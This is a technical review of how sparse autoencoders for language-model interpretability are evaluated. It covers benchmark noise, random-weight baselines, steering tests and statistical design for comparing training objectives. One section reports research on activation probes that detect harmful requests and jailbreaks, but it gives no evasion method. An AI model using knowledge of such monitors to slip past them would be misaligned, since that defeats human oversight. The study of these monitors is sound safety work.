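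The spread between seeds is also much larger than Chanin's rescoring noise. RAVEL scores for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE had a standard deviation of 0.049 across seeds, compared with 0.001 when Chanin rescored a single SAE. A RAVEL difference of 0.01 between two SAEs can therefore be real but due to their seeds rather than their training objectives.

### Insensitive benchmarks or SAEs that learn little?

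If a partly random SAE scores almost as well as a trained one, either the benchmarks fail to measure what training adds, or training adds little. Korznikov and colleagues favour the first explanation and describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs.

An SAE with 73,728 latents has so many that some will correlate with a labelled concept by chance, even if the encoder is random. On sparse probing, guessing would score 0.50, while the table shows 0.638 for the frozen encoder and 0.721 for the trained SAE. Random directions therefore account for more than 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

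Chanin found nearly the same gap but judged it differently. When he randomized all of an SAE's weights and set the threshold to keep L0 unchanged, its five-latent probing accuracy dropped from 0.858 to 0.744. With Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder, accuracy dropped from 0.849 to 0.731. Chanin counts a drop of this size as a pass for the benchmark, although he warns that the random SAE's score is high enough to be mistaken for a weak SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues call the frozen encoder competitive.

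Autointerp has a similar floor. Chanin's random SAE scored 0.694, about what a judge would get by answering "no" to every passage. The trained SAE scored 0.790, so trained SAEs' scores can differ only within the upper part of a fairly narrow range.

The restricted SAEs are also less restricted than they sound. In both decoder-frozen versions, the encoder trains freely, and sparse probing and autointerp use only the encoder's output. The soft-frozen decoder can also align with features far better than chance. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and still reach 0.6 with any feature orthogonal to that starting value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues prove that a soft-frozen latent is extremely unlikely to reach a similarity of 0.8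 with a given feature, but 0.6 may be enough for a useful edit.

The RAVEL scores support this explanation. They fell as the limit tightened, from 0.728 at a minimum similarity of 0.8 to 0.712 at 0.9 and 0.681 at 0.95. With the decoder frozen at the same kind of random start, the score was 0.562. One-latent probing didn't follow this pattern, with scores of 0.659, 0.639, 0.637 and 0.669 in the same order. RAVEL scores therefore seem to depend on what the decoder learns, but small movements are enough for most of the improvement.

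The second reading is based on the synthetic results and an observation about training. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that SAEs reconstruct activations mainly by combining nearly random directions well. But they report how close the directions were to their starting values only for the first 10% of training, and the directions could have moved much further afterwards.

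Both readings are probably partly right. Training clearly but modestly improves the detection of labelled concepts with a single latent, and the benchmarks understate whatever else it improves. A new objective usually changes an SAE far less than freezing half of its weights does, so it should affect these scores even less.

#### Vision benchmarks that separate trained from untrained SAEs

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that some benchmarks can distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones. No fair benchmark could do this if SAEs learned almost nothing. They scored trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations on data from two image collections, one of birds and one of everyday scenes.

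Several existing metrics did badly. One measure of how well an SAE preserves the neighbourhoods of the original data was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. A monosemanticity score similar to the one Jacquier and colleagues used to tune their sparsity penalties hardly changed across the three conditions, which weakens the evidence for those penalties but doesn't affect the class purity results.

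Two metrics that Klotz and colleagues had developed did separate the conditions. The first finds up to three latents that together match a human label such as "striped belly", and scores the match with F1. The second uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a solid and a striped belly, and checks whether the matched latents switch on or off. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored near zero on the second metric, which separated the conditions much more clearly than any of the others.

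The two metrics can rank trained SAEs differently. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, wider SAEs matched the labels better, but their latents responded less reliably to the edited images. A latent can therefore match a label statistically without tracking the attribute itself. Sparse probing on language models might also give high scores to such matches.

Klotz and colleagues designed both the successful metrics and the comparison, and an untrained SAE is easier to distinguish from a fully trained one than Korznikov and colleagues' partly trained SAEs are. The results also concern image models, where scores depend heavily on the underlying model. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng compared 60 SAEs across five vision models and found that the choice of vision model dominated the variance in scores.

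### Doubts about the absorption metric

The absorption score has no noise threshold like those in Chanin's audit, and researchers have developed and used it almost entirely on the task of detecting a word's first letter.

kubadvorak's blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* disputes whether the score works on other concepts. It compares two ways of detecting absorption on Gemma Scope SAEs. The projection method, which SAEBench uses, checks whether another latent supplies the concept's direction when the main latent is inactive. The older ablation method checks whether the language model relies on that other latent to answer a question about the concept.

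The two methods gave different results when tested for absorption on whether a word starts with a capital letter. The projection method flagged 12% of 130 candidate tokens, compared with 3% for a random direction. The ablation method found no absorption in 727 candidates on Gemma-2-2B or in 273 on Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B answered the capitalisation questions with 91% accuracy, so the lack of detections there is not explained by the model being too weak for the task. The test was also not broken, since the ablation method detected absorption for spelling at the same layer.

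kubadvorak suggests that the SAE spreads capitalisation over several latents, and that the projection method mistakes one of them for a substitute. The ablation method has a weakness of its own. On first letters, its absorption rate rose from 0.011 to 0.030 as the model's accuracy on the task improved from 53% to 97%, while the projection rate stayed near 0.60. A low ablation rate may therefore partly reflect a model that is bad at the task.

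This is one unreviewed test with only one well-powered property, and the 12% is only slightly above the random baseline. The test gives little reason to doubt the Matryoshka SAE's large drop in absorption, because that result concerns first letters, where both methods find absorption. It gives more reason not to assume that an absorption score on first letters applies to other concepts, or that a rate of 0.5 means the model relies on substitute latents half the time.

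### What a flat score can rule out

Near-equal scores are most informative on sae-probes. If two SAEs score within 0.004 of each other with one latent, their best single latents probably detect the 113 labelled concepts about equally well. This result applies only to concepts like those in the benchmark, and extending it from the two SAEs to their training objectives would require more training seeds.

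The same flat score can occur even when an SAE has improved greatly in other ways. A better decoder can't change the score, and latents that fire less often on the wrong inputs may not change it either. A flat RAVEL score could indicate that the decoder hasn't improved, but only at a layer where trained SAEs score well above 0.5. A flat score on SCR or TPP is hardly evidence against an improvement, since a real one could leave either score unchanged or lower it.

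These limits weaken some results on reconstruction more than others. Kantamneni and colleagues found that newer SAEs are no better at probing. This is fairly strong evidence against a large gain in detecting concepts with a few latents, because probing scores separate trained from random encoders and track recovery on synthetic data. It is weak evidence against gains of one or two hundredths. SAEBench's similar scores for TopK, BatchTopK, Gated and JumpReLU are harder to interpret, because they are based partly on SCR and TPP and each setting was trained only once.

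## Do benchmark gains carry over to steering and monitoring?

Benchmark scores are a weak guide to how useful an SAE will be in practice. SAEs with higher autointerp scores are only slightly better at steering a language model's output, and the choice of latents seems to matter more than the SAE's design. Simpler methods have usually beaten SAEs at both steering and detecting harmful requests. The main defence of SAEs is that they are better suited to discovering unknown concepts, which neither task measures.

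### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the link directly. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), five designs (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU) and six sparsity levels (L0 from about 50 to 820). Each SAE had about 16,000 latents and used a middle layer.

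For each SAE, researchers averaged the autointerp scores of 1,000 latents, then tried to steer with 100 of those latents while the model answered ordinary instructions. For example, steering with a "cake" latent should make the model talk about cake when someone asks about its favourite food.

The steering score comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for methods of controlling language models. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), how well it follows the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

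$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall. A zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score 0, so a method gets no credit for inserting cake into an answer that no longer makes sense.

Wang and colleagues compared SAEs' autointerp and steering scores using Kendall's tau, the share of SAE pairs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Over all 90 SAEs, tau was 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419), so the SAE with the higher autointerp score was better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

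That figure mixes the effects of design, sparsity and language model. Comparing designs at the same sparsity is more relevant to training objectives. The average tau in that comparison was 0.165, and the interval of −0.029 to 0.359 includes zero. The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54 at an L0 of 50 and 0.35 at 80. It was slightly negative at 520 and 820. Autointerp may therefore be more informative than the average suggests at the L0 values researchers usually choose.

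Even this comparison mixes the effect of SAE design with differences between language models. Each sparsity level has 15 SAEs, five for each of three language models, so 75 of the 105 pairs compare SAEs trained on different models. Part of the correlation could exist because some models are easier both to interpret and to steer.

The true correlation could also be stronger than measured here, because noise in the autointerp scores pulls the measured value towards zero. The steering scores are noisy too, since each SAE was tested on its own 100 concepts and some concepts are easier to steer towards than others.

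A weak correlation between autointerp scores and steering performance is plausible even without noise, because autointerp depends on the encoder and steering depends on the decoder direction. A latent can fire on exactly the right text even if steering with its decoder direction has little effect on the model's output.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found this difference in individual latents. The paper identifies the tokens that a latent's decoder direction most promotes. A latent's input score measures how well these tokens match the text that activates it, and its output score measures how well they match what the model writes when the latent is amplified. Latents with high output scores steered much better. Those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the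 desired concept.

Wang and colleagues proposed another way to choose latents. They amplify one latent and measure the change in the negative log probability of the model's most likely next token. If that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, the measure falls from 0.69 to 0.22, a change of −0.47. They rank latents by the size of this change, test several groups of highly ranked latents and keep the group that steers best. The average steering scores were:

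| Selection of latents | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in next-token probability | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The new method more than doubled the score compared with no selection. Wang and colleagues report a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but this is the average difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. Relative to the output score's results, the improvements are 41%, 37% and 13%. The output score did better in three of the 15 combinations of model and design.

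These gains are probably somewhat inflated. Wang and colleagues used steering results to pick the best group for each SAE, so some of the improvement could be luck. Even if every group were equally good, the highest of several noisy scores would usually be above average.

After selection, tau over all 90 SAEs fell to 0.082 (interval −0.056 to 0.224). Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer most effectively. But they compared the steering scores with the same SAE-wide autointerp averages, which mostly describe latents that the selection had discarded, so the result doesn't show whether the selected latents are easy or hard to interpret. At matched sparsity, tau fell only from 0.165 to 0.100, and the interval still included zero.

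#### Selection or training?

These results suggest that selecting latents well improves steering more than using a better SAE does. Before selection, the best and worst SAE designs on the same language model differed by at most about 0.06 in steering score. Selecting latents raised the average score by 0.15 to 0.23 and required no new training.

Training could still matter, because all five designs were built mainly to reconstruct activations with few latents, and the study didn't include Matryoshka SAEs. The designs also differed more after selection, with scores on Gemma-2-2B ranging from 0.238 for JumpReLU to 0.516 for BatchTopK. But ReLU was the best design on Gemma-2-9B, and there was only one SAE per setting, so these differences may not hold if the SAEs are retrained. Wang and colleagues suggest training SAEs directly for steering, which would be a more relevant test of what a new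 objective can do.

Later papers continue to study which latents to select for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents whose activations best match a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering it. It suggests also using latents with similar directions, because an SAE may have split one concept among several of them. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first discards latents that barely change the model's output, then tests the rest. The choice of layer can also matter a great deal. In that paper's tests on a 9-billion-parameter model, only 2.7% of the tested latents at layer 20 needed more than the maximum steering strength, compared with 46% at layer 36.

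### How SAEs compare with simpler methods

AxBench shows how far SAEs lagged behind other methods before these improvements. Wu and colleagues tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept, a language model generated 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without.

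The benchmark measures both detection and steering. These are the average results for some of the methods:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
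| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting tells the model to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction per concept and trains it for both detection and steering. Difference in means takes the average activation on text with the concept and subtracts the average on text without it.

The smallest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the SAE-steered answers failed completely on at least one criterion.

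In the two SAE rows, using labelled examples to choose the latent raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The linear probe had nearly the best detection score but a worse steering score than either SAE method. So better detection can come without better steering, even in methods other than SAEs, and an objective that raises sparse probing scores may not improve steering.

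The comparison favours SAEs in one way, because the concepts came from the SAEs' own latents and each SAE should therefore have had a suitable latent for every concept. But if Neuronpedia's description of a latent was wrong, the benchmark scored the SAE on steering towards a concept that the latent didn't represent. Wu and colleagues say that the descriptions often focus on individual tokens and miss broader ideas, and they partly blame this for the SAEs' poor results.

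#### Better labels for the same SAEs

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation with public Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-9B. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. For example, they labelled a latent "baseball" if it fired often in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They ignored rare tags, discarded latents with low output scores and kept the 50 best matches between latents and tags for each website.

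With these labels, SAE steering on several of the websites came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, which was about 0.6 on this model. It was still worse than prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen instead used 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions, they got poor results similar to AxBench's.

This is good evidence that AxBench underestimated what some latents can do, but it doesn't show that SAEs match LoRA on the same task. In AxBench, every method had to steer towards a given list of concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen's method selected the 50 concepts for which it had the best latents. Someone who needs to steer towards one particular concept may find that the SAE has no good latent for it.

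The improvement required no change to the SAEs' training. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, and less sparse SAEs steered about as well as very sparse ones. The selected latents also did better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia descriptions, so the gain came from choosing better latents as well as from labelling them better.

### Detecting harmful intent

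Monitoring uses a probe on the model's activations to flag dangerous requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on this task and published largely negative results in March 2025. They had expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns than one that uses the whole activation.

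Probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B were trained to separate harmful from harmless requests. The 4,046 training examples included four kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and harmless tasks containing harmful-looking text, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. Another 3,850 examples came from other datasets and used two new jailbreaks and two new kinds of harmless task.

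An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The best single SAE latent didn't fit even the training data well. Probes with roughly 5 to 20 latents did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar data but were clearly worse on the unfamiliar set, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat conversations, which changed the training data but not the objective, closed about half the gap.

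The SAE's reconstruction caused part of the problem. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations, with no limit on the number of latents, and compared them with probes trained on the original activations. Using the reconstruction lowered the probe's score by 0.0018 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. Sparse probing benchmarks normally test on the same kind of data they train on, so they could easily miss a loss like this.

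The results don't show whether a better training objective would help. Harmful intent may depend on too many concepts for a few latents to capture, in which case even an ideal SAE would do badly. Or the SAE may have failed to learn the right latents, which a better objective could fix. Smith and colleagues think several causes probably contributed, and are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe. The linear probe also scored 0.999 on this test, so an SAE could hardly have done better.

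After these and other negative results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. It advised other researchers to work less on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity and more on fixing specific faults, and cited Matryoshka SAEs as a promising example.

#### Frequent latents and average scores

Smith and colleagues also noticed a problem with average autointerp scores, which count every latent equally even though some fire far more often than others. In an extreme case, 95% of an SAE's latents could each detect one pair of words, while the remaining 5% did nearly all the reconstruction and had no interpretable meaning. The SAE would have a high average score, but most of the latents active on any given text would be uninterpretable. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it fires.

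They then changed the JumpReLU objective to discourage very frequent latents. The usual L0 penalty depends only on the average firing rate, so two latents that each fire on 10% of tokens receive the same total penalty as one that fires on 19% and another that fires on 1%. They added a penalty on the squared rates, which is higher for the second pair (0.19² + 0.01² ≈ 0.036) than for the first (0.1² + 0.1² = 0.020). This removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Its effect on the weighted autointerp score ranged from neutral to positive. An average that ignores frequency could understate such a gain.

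### Discovering unknown concepts

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that steering and detection are the wrong tests of what SAEs do best. In both tasks, the researcher already knows the concept and can write a prompt or collect labelled examples. An SAE produces a long list of possible concepts without being told what to look for, so it may be most useful when nobody knows which concept matters.

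One example comes from an earlier study, in which Movva and colleagues investigated what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted clicks and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention protests get more clicks". This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic modelling, prompting a language model or using the original representations without an SAE. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

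In another example, researchers studied how a language model writes rhymes. After a first line that ended in "grab it", they found that a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which it then ended with that word. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and experiments that changed the activations supported the idea. The researchers used a close relative of the standard SAE.

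Peng and colleagues point out that an imperfect latent does less harm in this kind of work. Once a researcher has used the SAE to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label the headlines directly and test it without the SAE. The hypothesis could still be right even if the latent missed a third of the protest headlines, whereas a monitor that missed a third of harmful requests would be much less useful.

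The defence is reasonable, but SAEs also need to be compared with simpler methods for discovery. Smith and colleagues used an SAE to discover that all the questions in their data were in the harmless set, so a probe could have learned to detect question marks. They cleaned the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well. The discovery was real, but Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in datasets without using an SAE.

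These examples compare SAEs with other methods, so they don't show which training objective is best for discovery. The faults that matter for discovery may also differ from those that matter for monitoring. If absorption kept a "protest" latent from activating on some headlines, a researcher could still find the right hypothesis. A latent that mixed rabbits with other animals would be a bigger problem in the rhyming example, because it couldn't show which word the model had planned. An objective that made latents more specific might therefore help discovery even if it didn't improve steering.

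## How should a claimed gain be tested?

In a fair test, researchers train several pairs of SAEs that differ only in their objective and compare them on a score chosen beforehand. They also show that this score can detect a real improvement of the size that matters. They have to make most of the decisions before training, because each choice made after seeing the results increases the risk of mistaking random variation for progress.

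### The aim and its measure

The researcher first states what the objective should change in the SAE and how to measure that change on held-out text. A lower training loss is weaker evidence, because training may only estimate the quantity roughly. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026), which introduced the DPSAE, estimated readout distortion from random targets during training but calculated it exactly on 16,384 held-out tokens for the final comparison.

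Comparing an objective with a scrambled version of itself can show how much of a gain comes from the stated idea. In the synthetic experiments, Deshpande's weighted loss protected a chosen set of targets, and a control used the same loss with those targets shuffled between examples. The real loss reduced distortion on the protected targets by 25.3% compared with an ordinary SAE, but by 14.1% compared with the scrambled control. Roughly half of the benefit therefore seems to come from using any loss of this kind, even one that protects the wrong targets.

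### One main score and a smallest worthwhile gain

The main external score should be one that the objective would be expected to improve. For example, an objective that makes latents fire more precisely could raise a sparse probing score. RAVEL is a more sensible choice if the objective changes only the SAE's output.

The researcher also has to decide on the smallest gain that would justify using the new objective. Without that number, they can't tell a flat result from an imprecise one. The score's usable range can help them choose it. On sae-probes with five latents, Chanin measured 0.881 for a Gemma Scope SAE and 0.745 for an SAE with random weights and a matching L0. A gain of 0.005 would be about 4% of that difference. That might be worthwhile if the new objective needs no extra resources, but probably not if it doubles the training time.

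Testing many scores makes a false gain likely. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of showing a gain that doesn't exist, the chance of at least one false gain is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

For the 34 scores in one of Chanin's experiments, it would be about 83%. Real scores are not fully independent, which lowers these figures, but perhaps not by much when the SAEs are similar. Chanin calculated the rank correlations between different scores for the same SAEs. They averaged 0.44 for his four dissimilar SAEs and only 0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants. Among the variants, the rankings from sparse probing with one latent and with ten were even negatively correlated.

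Testing at several L0 values, widths or layers multiplies the number of tests, so ten scores at five L0 values make fifty tests. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of ten scores has to pass at 0.5%. With five pairs of SAEs, that makes every confidence interval about two thirds wider. Naming one main score in advance avoids this widening. The other scores are still worth reporting, but a surprising gain on one of them needs a new test with new SAEs.

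### Matched pairs and equal tuning

A claimed gain can be tested by training pairs of SAEs that differ only in their objective, as in Deshpande's GPT-2 experiment, with a new seed for each pair. If the new objective slows training, an additional baseline trained for the same computing time can show whether the extra time alone would produce the same gain.

Tuning a new objective more than the baseline can create an apparent gain by itself. Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.003, and a researcher tries the new objective with five settings that are all as good as the baseline. On average, the best of the five runs will score about 0.0035 above their true level by chance. If the baseline had only one run, the new objective will appear better by about that amount on average.

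Giving the baseline five runs as well makes the comparison fairer. Retraining both methods with their chosen settings and new seeds, then comparing only the new runs, is better still. The luck that helped a setting get chosen then doesn't affect the result.

The baseline also needs training settings that suit it. In the beta version of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs seemed to have the least absorption, but this ranking reversed once Karvonen and colleagues trained them properly. A new objective could easily have looked better or worse than it was, depending on which ReLU SAEs its developer compared it with.

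### Equal L0 or each method's best L0

Benchmark scores can depend more on L0 than on the objective. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, scored public Gemma Scope SAEs at a range of sparsities. These are the results for SAEs with 16,000 latents:

| L0 | sae-probes accuracy, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.734 | 0.599 |
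| 41 | 0.752 | 0.664 |
| 82 | 0.763 | 0.696 |
| 176 | 0.768 | 0.721 |
| 445 | 0.773 | 0.749 |

The probing and RAVEL scores both rise with each increase in L0. Increasing the number of active latents by 10% between an L0 of 22 and 41 would add roughly 0.003 to the probing score and 0.01 to the RAVEL score, whatever the training objective.

The relevant L0 is the SAE's L0 during the benchmark, which can differ from its training target. Deshpande's BatchTopK SAEs had a target of 32 but averaged between 30.5 and 31.3 active latents at inference. The DPSAEs were slightly sparser than the SAEs they were paired with, so a higher L0 can't explain their lower distortion.

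Comparing SAEs at equal L0 is the most direct test of an objective because it rules out sparsity as the explanation for a gain. But one objective may work best at an L0 of 50 and another at 150, so a comparison at a single value can favour either. Comparing each method at its own best L0 avoids this and shows which SAE someone should use for the task.

The best-L0 comparison has the bias described above, because choosing the best of several sparsities is a form of tuning. If scores keep rising with L0, as they do here, the best SAE will usually be the densest one trained, so the result depends on the highest L0 the researcher tried. An SAE with 445 active latents per token also gives a person far more to read than one with 41, and neither score reflects this difference.

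A sensible main test compares the two methods at equal L0 across a range of values. For each seed, the researcher could train both SAEs at L0 values of 40, 80 and 160 and average the three differences in benchmark score. This gives one number per seed, so the main comparison needs only one test. If the measured L0 values don't quite match, the researcher can correct for that by interpolating between neighbouring points on each method's curve. The paper should still show the full curves, because an average could hide an advantage that reverses at high L0. As a secondary result, it can compare the methods at their best L0 values, chosen on separate pilot runs.

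### Three sources of variation

Even with L0 matched, the difference between two SAEs can vary for three reasons. Scoring the same SAEs again gives slightly different results, training new SAEs gives different latents, and another set of tasks might favour a different SAE. A simple model keeps these apart. Let the measured difference for pair i on task j be

$$D_{ij} = \delta + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

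where δ is the true average gain, a_i is the luck of that pair's training runs, b_j is how much more or less than average the new objective helps on that task, and e_ij is scoring noise. With n pairs, m tasks and r scorings of each SAE, the variance of the average difference is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nmr}$$

With a single pair, n is 1, and the first term stays at its full size however many tasks or scorings the researcher adds. Resampling the test data from one pair cannot show how the gain would vary across new training runs, because every resample uses the same two trained SAEs and so contains the same a₁. With unlimited test data, the confidence interval would shrink to a single point, δ + a₁, and the researcher could not tell how much of it was luck. Deshpande says that the intervals in the DPSAE experiments apply only to the particular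 pairs that produced them.

#### Rescoring

Scoring noise is the easiest to reduce. With r scorings of each SAE, the noise threshold from Chanin's audit becomes

$$t \times s\sqrt{2/r}$$

where s is again the standard deviation between scorings of one SAE, and t depends on the number of scorings. This comes to about 2.3s for three scorings and 1.5s for five. Chanin's own rounded figures of 1.6s and 1.0s are too low. For SAEBench's one-latent sparse probing, three scorings would lower the threshold from 0.035 to about 0.020, and five would lower it to about 0.013.

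Part of the noise in autointerp scores comes from sampling different latents each time. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 latents repeatedly, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002. A fixed sample may not represent the whole SAE, though, so reusing one makes the score more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate.

#### Training seeds

Variation between training runs takes more compute to reduce, and its size is hard to predict. For BatchTopK SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, the standard deviation of RAVEL scores across seeds was 0.049 in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments but 0.003 to 0.009 in Vafaii and colleagues'. The two teams used different training text, widths and sparsities, and it isn't clear which of these explains the gap.

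The number of SAEs needed depends heavily on the standard deviation. For an 80% chance of detecting a RAVEL gain of 0.01 by comparing separate groups of SAEs, a researcher would need about five SAEs per objective if the standard deviation is 0.005, but nearly 400 if it is 0.049. The researcher can estimate the standard deviation first by running a small pilot with only the baseline.

A very large gain can be tested with fewer runs. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) describes three pairs of TopK SAEs, with a different decoder learning rule for each member of a pair. The new rule raised the average similarity between latents and planted features from 0.167 to 0.480, and similarity rose in all three pairs. That agreement is weak evidence by itself, since all three would rise by chance about one time in eight if the rule made no difference.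 Chance is an unlikely explanation because the rise was so large.

#### Tasks

More seeds don't help if the gain comes from a few unusual tasks. Suppose ten of the 113 tasks in sae-probes were about programming languages, and a new objective raised accuracy by 0.03 on those ten and had no effect on the rest. The average would rise by about 0.0027 for every seed, and enough seeds would show that this gain was real. But the objective would have improved only the detection of programming languages, with no sign that it improved the detection of other concepts.

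Grouping related tasks into families, as Deshpande did, and resampling whole families would reveal the problem. Resampling the 113 tasks one at a time would miss it, because that counts ten related tasks as ten separate confirmations. A table of gains by family would make it obvious. Other benchmarks have the same problem. Chanin cites work by Dehghani and colleagues on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, in which different subsets of the tasks ranked the same models substantially differently.

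### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher trains five matched pairs and measures their probing accuracy, averaged over L0 and tasks. All of the numbers here are invented.

| Seed | Ordinary objective | New objective | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.766 | +0.006 |
| 2 | 0.768 | 0.769 | +0.001 |
| 3 | 0.772 | 0.770 | −0.002 |
| 4 | 0.763 | 0.767 | +0.004 |
| 5 | 0.757 | 0.760 | +0.003 |

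The mean difference is 0.0024, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.0030. For five pairs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, so the interval is

$$0.0024 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{0.0030}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.0024 \pm 0.0038$$

or about −0.0014 to +0.0062. This excludes a gain of 0.01 but leaves a gain of 0.005 open, along with no gain at all. If the researcher had decided that only a gain of 0.01 would be worthwhile, the test has given a clear negative answer. If 0.005 would be worthwhile, the test hasn't settled the question. A researcher who chose between these thresholds after seeing the interval could report whichever answer they preferred.

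Pairing makes the result more precise in this example. If the researcher compared the two columns as separate groups, the interval would be twice as wide, running from about −0.005 to +0.010. The seeds that gave the ordinary SAE a high score mostly gave the new one a high score too, and taking differences removes that shared variation. Pairing may help less with real SAEs. If the new objective makes training proceed completely differently, a shared seed will do little to reduce the noise, but using one takes no extra effort.

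With ten pairs and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would narrow further, to about 0.0002 to 0.0046. The gain would then probably be real, but smaller than 0.005. The researcher should choose the number of pairs in advance, because someone who checks after every new pair and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero will find false gains more than 5% of the time. A safer rule is to add pairs until the interval reaches a chosen width, whatever the result.

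Many research groups could afford an experiment of this size. Three sparsities, five seeds and two objectives require 30 SAEs. Chanin's SAEs with 32,768 latents each took about three hours to train on 300 million tokens using one H100 GPU, so the main comparison would take about 90 GPU-hours. Training on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours per SAE, or about 360 GPU-hours for all 30. Running sae-probes would add 5 to 15 minutes per SAE once the language model's activations are stored. Tuning and controls would also add to both totals.

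### Controls

A result that shows no improvement is informative only if the test could have detected one. The best check is a positive control, which compares SAEs already known to differ in quality. Comparing an early checkpoint with a finished SAE is convenient, using the same benchmark, L0 values and number of seeds as the main test. If the test can't distinguish these two, it is unlikely to detect a smaller difference.

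The control may well fail. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens did nearly as well on sparse probing as those trained on 500 million. A researcher who gets a result like this should choose another benchmark before testing the new objective, because the current one can miss a large difference in training. In Chanin's audit, however, scores on sae-probes, RAVEL and autointerp rose throughout training for all four dissimilar SAEs.

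The positive control should also not be too easy. If an untrained SAE scores 0.1 below a finished one, detecting that gap doesn't show that the test could detect a gain of 0.005. Comparing several checkpoints with the finished SAE is more informative because it shows how small a difference the test can detect. The control also has to change the part of the SAE that the benchmark uses. Sparse probing, for instance, uses the encoder's activations, so damaging only the decoder would not affect the score.

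An SAE with frozen random weights provides a floor for benchmark scores. Korznikov and colleagues gave their frozen SAEs the same initial weights, data order and settings as the fully trained ones, so the difference in scores measures what training the frozen part added. They tested five sparsity levels but repeated the runs over three seeds only at an L0 of 160. For a new objective, it would be useful to train the frozen version with both the old and the new loss. If the new loss raises the frozen SAE's score as much as the fully trained SAE's, the gain doesn't depend on directions the frozen SAE couldn't learn.

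A probe on the raw activations is a practical reference point for sparse probing scores. If that probe easily beats both SAEs, a higher score for one SAE may still mean that its latents are cleaner, but it is not a reason to use that SAE as a detector.

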